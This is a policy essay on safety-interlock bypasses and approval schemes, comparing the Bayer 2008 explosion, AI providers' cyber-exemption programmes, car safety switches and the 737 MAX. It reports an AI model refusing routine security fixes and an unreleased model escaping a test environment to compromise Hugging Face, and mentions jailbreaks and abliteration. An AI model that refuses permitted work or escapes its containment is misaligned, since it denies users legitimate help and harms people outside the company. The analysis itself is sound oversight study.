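In August 2008 Bayer was restarting the unit with a new control system and a new residue treater. Staff skipped the solvent fill. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve by hand, sending waste into a nearly empty, unheated vessel. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Equipment faults upstream had raised the methomyl in the waste from the usual level of about 22% to as much as 40%. Laboratory results pointed to the problem, but staff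 had not reviewed them. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the vessel was filling.

That evening the temperature began to rise. The operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the methomyl. Two workers went to find out why the vessel's pressure was rising, and a few minutes later, at 10:33 p.m., it burst. Eight other people were treated for possible chemical exposure, and county officials told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. A tank for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, stood about 70 feet from the vessel and survived behind a steel blanket. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the vessel might have caused a release from the tank if it had flown the other way and struck high on the tank's protective frame.

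Bayer required engineering approval to change or bypass a safety interlock, as well as a password that the control-room operators did not have. But supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in during start-up so that operators could bypass devices they found troublesome. Anyone at the screen could then bypass an interlock without approval.

Management had set no deadline and had left the decision to restart to a "self-directed" team. But methomyl stocks were falling, demand for the pesticide made from it was high, and the unit was using up solvent faster than expected. The technical adviser, who had never worked on a methomyl unit, had gone home by the evening of the explosion.

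An independent approver who required a reason for each bypass would probably have exposed the weak heater, perhaps years earlier, and someone could have repaired it. On the night of the accident, though, an approver who knew about the usual bypass and believed that the vessel held warm solvent might well have agreed to it. The investigators also blamed poor training, untested equipment and missing checks, so we cannot tell from this accident how much difference approval alone would have made. But they called the two interlocks the most important protection against a build-up of methomyl.

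Investigators had already recommended a review of the rules for temporary bypasses, including those at start-up, after a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under an earlier owner. In 2005 a Bayer team examining the unit's hazards noted that operators could change alarm settings and make unauthorised changes to the control program, but it recommended nothing about this and assumed that the interlocks would be working. The Chemical Safety Board later told Bayer to consider the risk of someone deliberately bypassing a safeguard in all its hazard reviews.

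### Two keys in computer security

Computer security has a similar rule, though it arose from a different concern. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included separation of privilege among their principles for designing secure systems. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so one mistake, trick or betrayal is not enough to open it. Their examples included bank safe-deposit boxes and the launching of nuclear weapons.

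The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a general and a specific form of this idea in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The general form, separation of duties, divides sensitive work so that nobody can abuse their authority without an accomplice. The specific form, dual authorisation, applies to commands that each organisation chooses, and the computer carries these out only after two authorised people have approved them. NIST suggests rotating the people who approve, to make collusion harder. It also advises caution where safety may depend on an immediate response, since waiting for a second person causes delay.

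For the AI service, an engineer would enter the command to disable the filter, and the system would hold it until somebody else approved it from a separate account. The system would not let the engineer approve their own request. It would also have to log out unattended accounts, to avoid repeating Bayer's mistake of leaving them logged in.

Two engineers on the same shift, both anxious to end the same outage, can satisfy a dual-authorisation rule without either being independent of production. Requiring both to approve gives good protection against a stolen password or a mistyped command, but they probably share the same view of whether the risk is worth taking. A process-safety specialist would want the second approver to come from a team that isn't judged by the service's uptime. That person must also understand the filter well enough to refuse for a good reason, and a small company may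 have no one who meets both conditions.

### When approval becomes a formality

A second signature may add very little protection. Most requests are reasonable, so an approver who always says yes will nearly always be right, and will gradually stop reading closely. The approver often knows only what the requester has written. Each may also assume the other has checked the details.

In Bayer's own safety review before the 2008 restart, the team used an eight-page checklist for the new vessel. They answered "yes" when asked whether adequate operating procedures covered the change, although nobody had updated the procedures for the new control system. The reviewers of the control system marked unfinished equipment checks as complete. They missed a valve that nobody had installed and another that was broken, and both faults helped to concentrate the methomyl. Many people had a formal part in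 deciding whether the unit was ready, but it still started in a dangerous state.

IEC 61511 has some defences against this. The hazard analysis it requires gives an approver specific things to check, such as whether someone is watching the second gauge. A time limit means the bypass has to be reconsidered if the repair is late. An alarm or other indication makes everyone in the control room aware of the bypass, including people who never saw the form. A manager can later check the log for patterns worth investigating, such as three hundred approvals without one refusal or added condition.

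The standard also calls for outside scrutiny of the whole safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition distinguishes auditors, who check from the records whether people followed the procedures, from assessors, who judge whether the arrangements are good enough. An auditor could pass a plant where supervisors sign every form without reading it, a problem an assessor is more likely to notice. The guidance recommends at least one assessor who is independent of the project team and senior enough for others to take their concerns seriously. But assessors come only at particular stages in a system's life, so they will not be there when an operator asks for a bypass in the middle of the night.

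Evidence that independent oversight reduces accidents is limited. The Chemical Safety Board points to Contra Costa County in California, where county engineers, funded by fees from the plants, inspect refineries and chemical works every three years. Major accidents and releases at these plants fell from 11 in 2001 to none in 2009. The drop is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of plants with no comparison group, and the inspectors did not approve individual bypasses. Federal inspectors, who were also independent of the company they inspected, cited Bayer in 2005 for deficient hazard analyses but did not go back to verify that it had fully corrected them.

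## The case for letting the AI provider grant exemptions

AI providers argue that a customer should not decide alone to turn off a model's filter when outsiders may be harmed. In their schemes, the provider examines the customer before granting or refusing an exemption. An approver at a chemical plant can work out who would be hurt if a tank overflowed, but a company that turns off an AI model's filter often can't tell who might be harmed. For example, one of its users might get the model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital has no contract with the company and no say over the filter, and it may never learn which model the attacker used.

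Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies this argument to computer security, which it calls "inherently dual use". The skills that help a security team find and repair a weakness also help a criminal exploit it. Both may send identical requests, which a filter that checks one request at a time cannot tell apart, so it helps to know who is asking. A provider can check a customer's identity once and rely on the result for every later request. It also sees the traffic of many customers, so it could recognise a method of misuse that any one of them would meet only once.

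*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, who want the US government to make cloud-computing companies verify the identity of customers developing advanced AI, much as banks verify theirs. Ansari thinks the same companies could also check who sends requests to finished models. That would be harder, because the requests are small and numerous and often come from other programs. It would also intrude more on users' privacy than monitoring model training would.

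Vetting makes the same two kinds of error as a filter. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an exemption and 100 of them are criminals. A check that rejects 90% of the criminals and 10% of the honest applicants will approve 10 criminals and 8,910 honest people. The share of criminals falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 892, but the check also turns away 990 people with legitimate work. A criminal who steals an approved customer's password avoids the check, so providers also set rules for how approved customers protect their accounts.

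Unlike the bypasses that operators want during an outage, these exemptions may last for months, because the filter is usually working as its designers intended but blocks work that a particular customer needs to do. In the invented AI service, a four-hour bypass for a customer with 2% of the traffic let through 0.3 extra harmful requests. A year's exemption for the same customer would let through about 657, or about 66 if vetting ensured that the customer sent only a tenth of its expected share. The provider's judgement of the customer therefore matters much more over a year than over four hours.

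### What customers can change without asking

Microsoft lets customers adjust its content filter, but they need its approval to turn it off. According to Microsoft's guide *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, only "managed customers" could apply for this around 2024, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Most customers therefore couldn't apply, and the most they could do was set the filter to block only high-severity content.

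Microsoft left its detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions) off by default, and any customer could turn it on or off. Customers therefore needed permission to stop filtering insults, but not to run a model without jailbreak detection.

A customer who is refused an exemption may learn little about why. In January 2025, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum of constant trouble with overly strict filters and asked for help removing them (nonplasmic, 2025, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*). A volunteer moderator could only guess that Microsoft's responsible AI policies "might" explain the rejection, and suggested reapplying with more detail.

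Google also divides control by type of content. Developers who use its Gemini models can adjust the thresholds for several kinds of harm, but they can't change some filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material. Amazon gives customers more control. It sells Bedrock Guardrails as a separate layer, and customers choose what it blocks, how strictly, and whether to use it.

Amazon's design is the closest of the three to leaving the switch with the operator, but it covers only Amazon's layer. A customer who runs one of Anthropic's models through Amazon still needs Anthropic's permission to relax Anthropic's own cybersecurity safeguards. Companies that build products on these models are in the same position. *Cyber Safeguards*, from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, tells customers that Anthropic imposes the blocks they meet and sets all the terms for lifting them. A customer may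 have to deal with several companies before finding the one that can lift a block.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI and Anthropic began with different ideas about how many people should get exemptions for security work. In April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI was adding levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which gave more capable tools to users who passed stricter checks.

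That scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two levels. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins, and both individuals and organisations can apply for it. Daybreak Red covers more advanced work, including authorised attempts to break into systems, and individuals cannot apply for it.

A company that wants an exemption fills in a form and then proves its identity to Persona, a verification service. OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible and for which level. Approval alone doesn't change how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an administrator at the customer must enable Daybreak for particular employees or a particular internal project. An employee who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must then also turn on a toggle that is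 off by default.

OpenAI approves the customer for an exemption in advance, and the customer's administrator decides which employees may use it. Those employees then activate it for the work that needs it, so nobody at OpenAI has to be available when a break-in happens. Everyone else at the company keeps the standard safeguards. In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for exempted work, but many can now restrict an exemption to one project.

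The exemption also depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. This is sensible if stronger models can do more damage, but a security team can lose part of its exemption by moving to a newer model.

In August, some approved users lost their access because of a mistake in OpenAI's vetting process. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical problem, removed access from the individual accounts affected, and asked people to apply again under the current rules. It apologised but didn't promise to restore anyone's access. At that time, applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not change the result.

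In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described having approved access for more than a month, losing it through the error, and then failing the new check. If that account is accurate, applying early did not protect the user. The user also seems to have had less recourse than an operator who wants to bypass a level sensor, who can argue with the supervisor who refuses to sign the form.

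### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026 Anthropic ran two schemes for security work. Project Glasswing let organisations that protect critical software use Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access by June, according to Fortune (2026). The Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic combined the two schemes on 6 October (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026).

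Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three tiers. In the table, penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a weakness.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
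| Red Team Access | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set a target of seven business days for responding to every application. In early December, reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. The tiers now have separate response targets, which make the lowest tier faster, and applicants who qualify for it can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher tier.

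To prove their identity, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does red-team work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a weakness. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide a document such as a redacted test report.

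Every organisation that applies must declare that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and that it replaces its programs' credentials at least every seven days. The upper tiers also require controls such as background checks and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic can check some of this, since a workspace (a separate area of a customer's account) stays inactive until its settings comply, but it seems to rely largely on the customer's word for background checks.

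**User limits.** In Anthropic's console for developers, every administrator counts towards the limits of 75 and 25, whether or not they do security work. A firm with Specialized Access and ten administrators therefore has 15 of its 25 places left for testers. If the firm exceeds the limit, every workspace loses the exemption until the firm has few enough users again. This stops a small exception from growing unnoticed, but a manager who adds one person too many during a break-in could lose the exemption for the whole team. Removing a user fixes the problem quickly, provided that somebody realises what has happened.

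Anthropic normally requires customers to let it keep data from their use of the scheme, so that it can look for misuse. By default, its staff must also be able to review requests that automated systems flag. This monitoring is the scheme's main safeguard once the filter stops blocking requests. However, an organisation that already has a data-retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the scheme for its own internal work with no retention. Such organisations may have good reasons for secrecy, but Anthropic will have less evidence if one of their accounts is misused.

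The exemption applies only to cybersecurity, so the biology safeguards stay on. Even in the top tier, Anthropic prohibits activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), election interference and the mass destruction of data. A security firm approved for its own security work needs further approval for each service it sells, and its clients may usually see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Otherwise one approved firm could pass the exemption on to hundreds of companies that Anthropic had never checked.

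Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for current models. In the October version, Anthropic also listed reasons it might refuse an organisation, including the risk that somebody could divert the model's capabilities or legally compel the customer to share its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A power-grid tester in another country therefore needs a review involving the US government, even if their own government has already authorised the tests.

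Anthropic's page gives no end date for exemptions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw one "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies, but a customer who follows them apparently never has to explain why the exemption is still necessary. At the refinery in Port Arthur, somebody has to reauthorise a bypass after 60 hours. That would be far too short for a team that analyses malicious software every day. A yearly review would be more reasonable, and would catch teams that have changed their work or closed.

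### Defenders who met the filter

The main objection to these schemes is that the people who most need an exemption may not have one when an attack begins. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, makes this objection. The title refers to the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how a piece of malware works. An analyst then has to do the work by hand while the intruder is still inside the network.

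Bianco's example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, the model refused. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They got their analysis, but the switch delayed it. Bianco doesn't say by how much, and points out that most organisations lack the skill to make such a change during an emergency.

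Attackers can use the same open-weight models without anyone's permission. They can also strip out a model's trained refusals (abliteration), though Bianco thinks they rarely need to. Bianco argues that the restrictions used to be worth accepting because commercial models were much better, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, while new commercial models have become more restrictive. Bianco therefore wants security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse in the first place. The aim is "operational sovereignty", meaning that defenders have the final say over what their AI may do.

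Fortune lists Cisco among the firms that had access to Mythos by June, two months before Bianco's article. Early access for some large companies did not satisfy everyone who worked for them, and it did not help companies that weren't given it.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a more ordinary refusal, met by a developer with no such connections. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The developer ended up using GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, on servers in the European Union. That model demonstrated the problem, helped to fix it and confirmed that the fix worked.

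The developer resented having to hand over an ID and wait several business days for permission to protect their own service, with no guarantee of getting it. They wrote that a shop doesn't demand an application and a passport before selling a knife. They also objected that participants lose any exemption from data retention, which is only partly right because customers who already have one for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. But a small company without an exemption would have to let Anthropic retain its data, and may well see that as a risk to its secrets.

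### The providers' reply

Anthropic accepts that its filters stop legitimate work. When it announced the October scheme, it said that its generally available models block most cybersecurity tasks, which limits what malicious users can do, and that it is still trying to reduce false positives for people writing secure code. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards both strong and precise enough for its most capable models, and knew of no other developer that did. On this view, exempting vetted customers helps defenders while the filters remain too imprecise to recognise them.

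That is a reasonable answer to Bianco, provided defenders apply before they need the exemption. A hospital could get Defense Access now, assign it to three people and leave it unused until an intruder appears. If it applies only after finding the intruder, even the two-day target is far too slow. Bianco's fallback model would still be useful to approved teams, because both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that some legitimate requests may fail after approval.

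The reply is weaker in the developer's case. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need an exemption to review code or patch known problems. If the fix was as simple as the developer says, the block was a mistake by Anthropic's own standard, and asking for a passport is a poor remedy. But the developer also wanted to test whether published exploits would work against their service. Anthropic puts that kind of work in the Defense tier, and a criminal could describe the task in the same words.

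Providers can also help defenders without giving them an unrestricted model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from Anthropic, describes Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs. The customer gets much of the benefit, while Anthropic keeps control over how the model works. A tool like this might have been enough for the developer's first request, though it was available only on Anthropic's Enterprise plans.

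A provider can argue that it is still worth denying a better model to criminals who use open-weight ones. Even a few months' lead gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified weaknesses between April and July, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the total have been rated high or critical severity so far.

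Those figures suggest that vetted access has been very useful, but they don't show how many of the weaknesses an open-weight model would have found. If it would have found nearly all of them, the restrictions mostly burden honest users, as Bianco believes. If it would have found only a small fraction, keeping the stronger models away from attackers may prevent a lot of harm. Neither Bianco nor Anthropic directly compares the models, although their disagreement largely depends on that comparison.

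### Who checks the provider

The provider has conflicts of interest too. It earns money from customers who want fewer restrictions, so it may approve too many exemptions. But it also gets the blame if an approved customer causes a disaster, while a refused customer's losses attract little attention, so it may approve too few. Unlike an approver at a chemical plant who isn't judged on production, a company that sells the model has a commercial reason to approve too many.

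Many AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Some of these discuss the removal of guardrails. Google DeepMind's framework says a model's weights need protection from theft partly because a thief could strip out the safeguards. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed trusted users to have a model with reduced safeguards if Anthropic itself judged that other controls gave an equivalent level of assurance. Its examples of such controls included vetting, monitoring and keeping logs, all of which the Cyber Verification Program uses.

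Outsiders have found these frameworks hard to use as a check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A framework that combined the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall.

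The companies scored especially poorly on independent oversight. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions and left it unclear who could veto them. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, and some have probably revised their frameworks since. Still, a customer or potential victim reading the frameworks in 2025 would have struggled to find out who could stop a bad exemption.

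California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If a company makes only a vague commitment, such as to "appropriate" vetting, a regulator would have to prove that the vetting was inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that the company missed a required step.

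Governments can intervene more directly, as the US government did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, officials reportedly acted after Amazon and other companies warned that people could jailbreak the models. Officials were also reportedly worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department later let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again but kept restricting Fable 5. According to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), Fable 5 also needed the department's permission to return in July.

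The government thus allowed the version with fewer safeguards back first, because only selected organisations could use it. That supports the providers' view that a customer's identity can matter more than the filter. It also shows that a provider can lose its authority over exemptions at short notice. The government does not depend on Anthropic's sales, but it has its own interests, over which customers abroad have little influence. It also normally has a role only in the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program, while Anthropic itself decides on the much larger group of Defense and Red Team applicants.

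Outside checks are weakest when the provider is the one using the model. Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern AI models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them. But using that technology depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a provider can disable its own safeguards without anyone's permission. To run a test, OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails from the model that broke into Hugging Face, according to Bianco. OpenAI had in effect granted itself an exemption, and the company that was harmed had no say in the decision.

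## The case for having no off switch at all

The fourth view is that designers should leave the off switch out of some safeguards, because operators, approvers and providers can all misuse a switch or lose control of it. A developer can still rebuild its own product, but everyone else has only the controls that the product offers.

If a safety component has no off switch, nobody can steal a password to disable it or forget to turn it back on, and no manager can order a tired engineer to switch it off. If Bayer's control system had offered no bypass, operators who found an interlock troublesome could not have bypassed it through the accounts that supervisors left logged in, and the plant would probably have had to repair its weak heater sooner. Without a switch, false trips keep causing trouble until somebody fixes the equipment, which gives its owner or maker a good reason to fix it quickly.

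This argument works best for a safeguard that prevents severe harm, seldom trips falsely and never has to be off for legitimate work. Google's filter for child sexual abuse material, which its customers can't adjust, probably qualifies. A refinery's shut-off valve also prevents severe harm, but technicians have to bypass parts of the system to test it. If false trips are common, having no switch means accepting the harm from each one.

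The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has decided whether drivers may switch off each of three safeguards, and it gave a different answer each time.

### Airbags: a switch for those who need one

NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) estimates that airbags had saved about 2,620 people by November 1997. They had also killed 87 people in low-speed crashes, or one for every 30 saved. The victims had been too close to the airbag when it inflated, usually because they were not wearing a seat belt properly or at all. Most people could avoid the danger by wearing a seat belt, moving the seat back and putting children in the rear, but a few could not, such as drivers who had to sit very near the steering wheel.

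Federal law barred dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment. In January 1997 the agency proposed an exemption under which any owner could have an airbag permanently disabled after signing a form saying they had read a brochure on the risks. The final rule, issued in November, was stricter and required owners to certify that they or another user of the vehicle belonged to a listed risk group, then obtain the agency's authorisation. A dealer could then install a key-operated switch with a warning light that showed when the airbag was off.

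NHTSA said that requiring owners to ask for permission would make them take the decision seriously, since most of them would be less safe with the air bag off. It also thought it should check the requests itself instead of leaving this to the businesses installing the switches, and it wanted to see from the start how many people applied and why. It preferred a switch to permanent removal because the owner could turn the bag off for one person and leave it on for the next.

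The approval process was not very demanding. The agency relied on owners to describe themselves honestly, though it reserved the right to investigate, and a computer helped prepare the authorisation letters. Once the switch was in the car, nobody checked how the owner used it. An owner with a good reason to turn the airbag off for a small child could also turn it off for a large adult.

A 1995 NHTSA rule let manufacturers fit a passenger airbag switch in vehicles with no rear seat, or with one too small for a rear-facing infant seat. Once switched off, the airbag stays off until somebody turns it back on with the key. If it came back on automatically, a parent who forgot to turn it off for the next trip would be driving with the infant in front of a live airbag. Someone may also forget to turn the airbag back on, leaving an adult passenger without one, so the agency wanted the warning light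 to be visible from the passenger's seat.

NHTSA described the retrofit switch as an interim measure until safer airbags arrived. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) then required future airbags to pose less risk, particularly to small women and young children. Opponents of switches want this outcome, because people have little reason to turn off an airbag that won't injure them. But the rule did nothing for the people who needed the switch, because they already owned older cars.

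### Stability control: off until the next start

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. NHTSA found in a study of crash data that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55% for passenger cars and 50% for light trucks and vans. Yet NHTSA's (2007) standard allows manufacturers to fit an "ESC Off" switch, which drivers can use without permission.

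Drivers can have ordinary reasons to switch off a system that limits wheel spin. A car stuck in snow or loose sand may need to spin its wheels to get out. The driver needs the switch at once and perhaps for only a few minutes, so it would make no sense to require an application and written permission from the federal government.

The main danger is that a driver who turns the system off in snow will forget to turn it back on afterwards. If the system prevents 55% of fatal single-vehicle crashes, such a crash is about 2.2 times (1/0.45) as likely without it. A driver who forgot would face that extra risk on every later journey. The standard, whose details NHTSA (2008) reviewed after manufacturers objected, therefore turns the system back on each time the driver starts the car. The driver can still choose to turn it off again.

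A restart is a convenient time to switch a bypassed safety component back on. The car is usually standing still, so a sudden change in handling won't surprise anyone, and most people restart their cars often enough that a forgotten bypass lasts hours instead of months.

### Emergency braking: no switch of its own

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has braked too little or not at all. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (May 2024) requires it on all new light vehicles. The agency expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Some of those people will be pedestrians, who have no say in whether a driver leaves the system on.

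The rule forbids manufacturers from installing a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, with an exception for law enforcement. Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider. They listed situations where automatic braking could be a nuisance or a hazard, including racetracks, parades, off-road driving and driving support cars in cycling races. A kayak on the roof might also confuse the sensors.

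NHTSA kept the ban in its reply of November 2024, which has the same title. It said a well-designed system would recognise the kayak and turn itself off, and that a manufacturer could build a car solely for racing without meeting road standards. It also allowed other controls to disable the braking as a side effect, such as "tow mode" or the low-range gears of some four-wheel-drive vehicles. In most cases the braking has to come back when the driver next starts the car. The agency reasoned that this covers the situations where braking would cause trouble without giving drivers a general way to disable it.

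So the strictest of the three rules still allows several narrow bypasses. It also lets the system reduce its performance or shut down completely if it detects a malfunction, provided that it lights a warning lamp. Toyota had pointed out that a car with a misaligned sensor might otherwise brake for no reason.

Volkswagen offered evidence that a driver's switch would do little harm. Its data covered over 12 million trips by more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers may turn the system off. Drivers had turned off the braking on less than 0.005% of those trips. If Americans did the same, and trips with the braking off were no more dangerous than the rest, the loss would be about 362 × 0.00005, or 0.02 lives a year. Even if Americans used the switch a hundred times as often, the loss would be about two lives a year.

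NHTSA answered that roads and driving habits differ between the United States and Europe. That's true, but the difference would have to be enormous to matter much. A better reply is that the drivers who turn off emergency braking may be the ones most likely to need it, which would make the average misleading. The European figures also suggest that few drivers would miss the switch, so a ban would burden drivers less but also do less good.

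The case for having no switch depends heavily on how often the new systems brake when they shouldn't, since a driver behind may not react in time. Manufacturers said the rule would increase false braking by requiring cars to avoid contact at higher speeds. The agency called this speculative, but it had no good data either, and its estimate of the benefits assumed that false braking would be no more common than in existing cars. It argued that benefits 17 to 21 times the costs left plenty of room for error. The rule includes two tests for false braking, and the agency can investigate other cases as safety defects. Manufacturers have already recalled cars for this fault, but recalls are slow, and until the repair the owner would have no lawful switch for turning the system off.

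The ban is not yet in force. The main industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

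In early tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The agency is now asking the public for data on false braking, two years after it dismissed manufacturers' worries about it. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it put road users in more danger (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group may be right about the danger, but the case for having no switch will be easier to judge once somebody has measured how often false braking happens.

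### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A function meant to keep the aircraft from pitching up too far had repeatedly pushed its nose down in error. The crew used a switch that disabled this function.

The function was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle helps hold the nose up or down. Pilots adjust that angle, or "trim" the aircraft, with electric switches on their control columns. MCAS adjusted it automatically when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their switches, but MCAS would start again if the sensor reading was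 still high.

The aircraft had two such sensors, and a false reading from either could activate MCAS. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off one of them on Flight 302.

After MCAS had activated twice, the crew moved the stabiliser cutout switches. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that this interrupted MCAS but left the pilots only a hand-turned wheel for moving the stabiliser. The switches worked, as flight data in AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* show that the stabiliser did not respond to a later command. But the nose was already trimmed too far down, and the pilots now had no electric power to correct the trim.

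The crew could not use the hand wheel because the aircraft was flying too fast. The Independent, citing the investigators' account, reported that they then restored power to try the electric switches again. That also restored MCAS, which forced the nose down once more. The aircraft hit the ground at about 575 miles an hour.

The cutout switches on earlier 737s were apparently more selective. According to the Wikipedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, both switches on the MAX disabled all electrical control of the stabiliser, unlike those on previous models. If the older arrangement had also controlled MCAS, the crew could have cut off the automatic commands and kept their own electric trim, so they would have had no reason to turn MCAS back on.

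Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have saved the aircraft with the switches they had. The Ethiopian authorities blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). According to an Ethiopian report quoted by AirInsight, the forces on the controls were "physically unmanageable" for the two pilots together. The American investigators agreed that MCAS had caused the dive but thought the crew's actions had mattered too. French investigators, who had little reason to protect Boeing, also criticized the Ethiopian report.

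The American argument is that the order of the steps mattered. After the crash of a Lion Air MAX in October 2018, Boeing told crews to counter the nose-down movement with their electric switches first, then use the cutout if necessary. In comments reported by AIN (2022), the NTSB says the forces would have stayed manageable, even with the switches at cutout, if the Ethiopian crew had first trimmed the nose back up. The engines had also remained at take-off thrust, and the extra speed made both the column and the wheel harder to move. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* attributes the thrust setting partly to the system failures.

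The NTSB may well be right that the procedure would have worked, but it was a poor one to depend on. The pilots had to undo the fault's effects before disabling its cause, within minutes of take-off, while the aircraft was giving them false readings. If they used the switch too early, they also lost the tool they needed to undo those effects. A switch that disabled only the faulty component would have been safe to use before or after undoing them.

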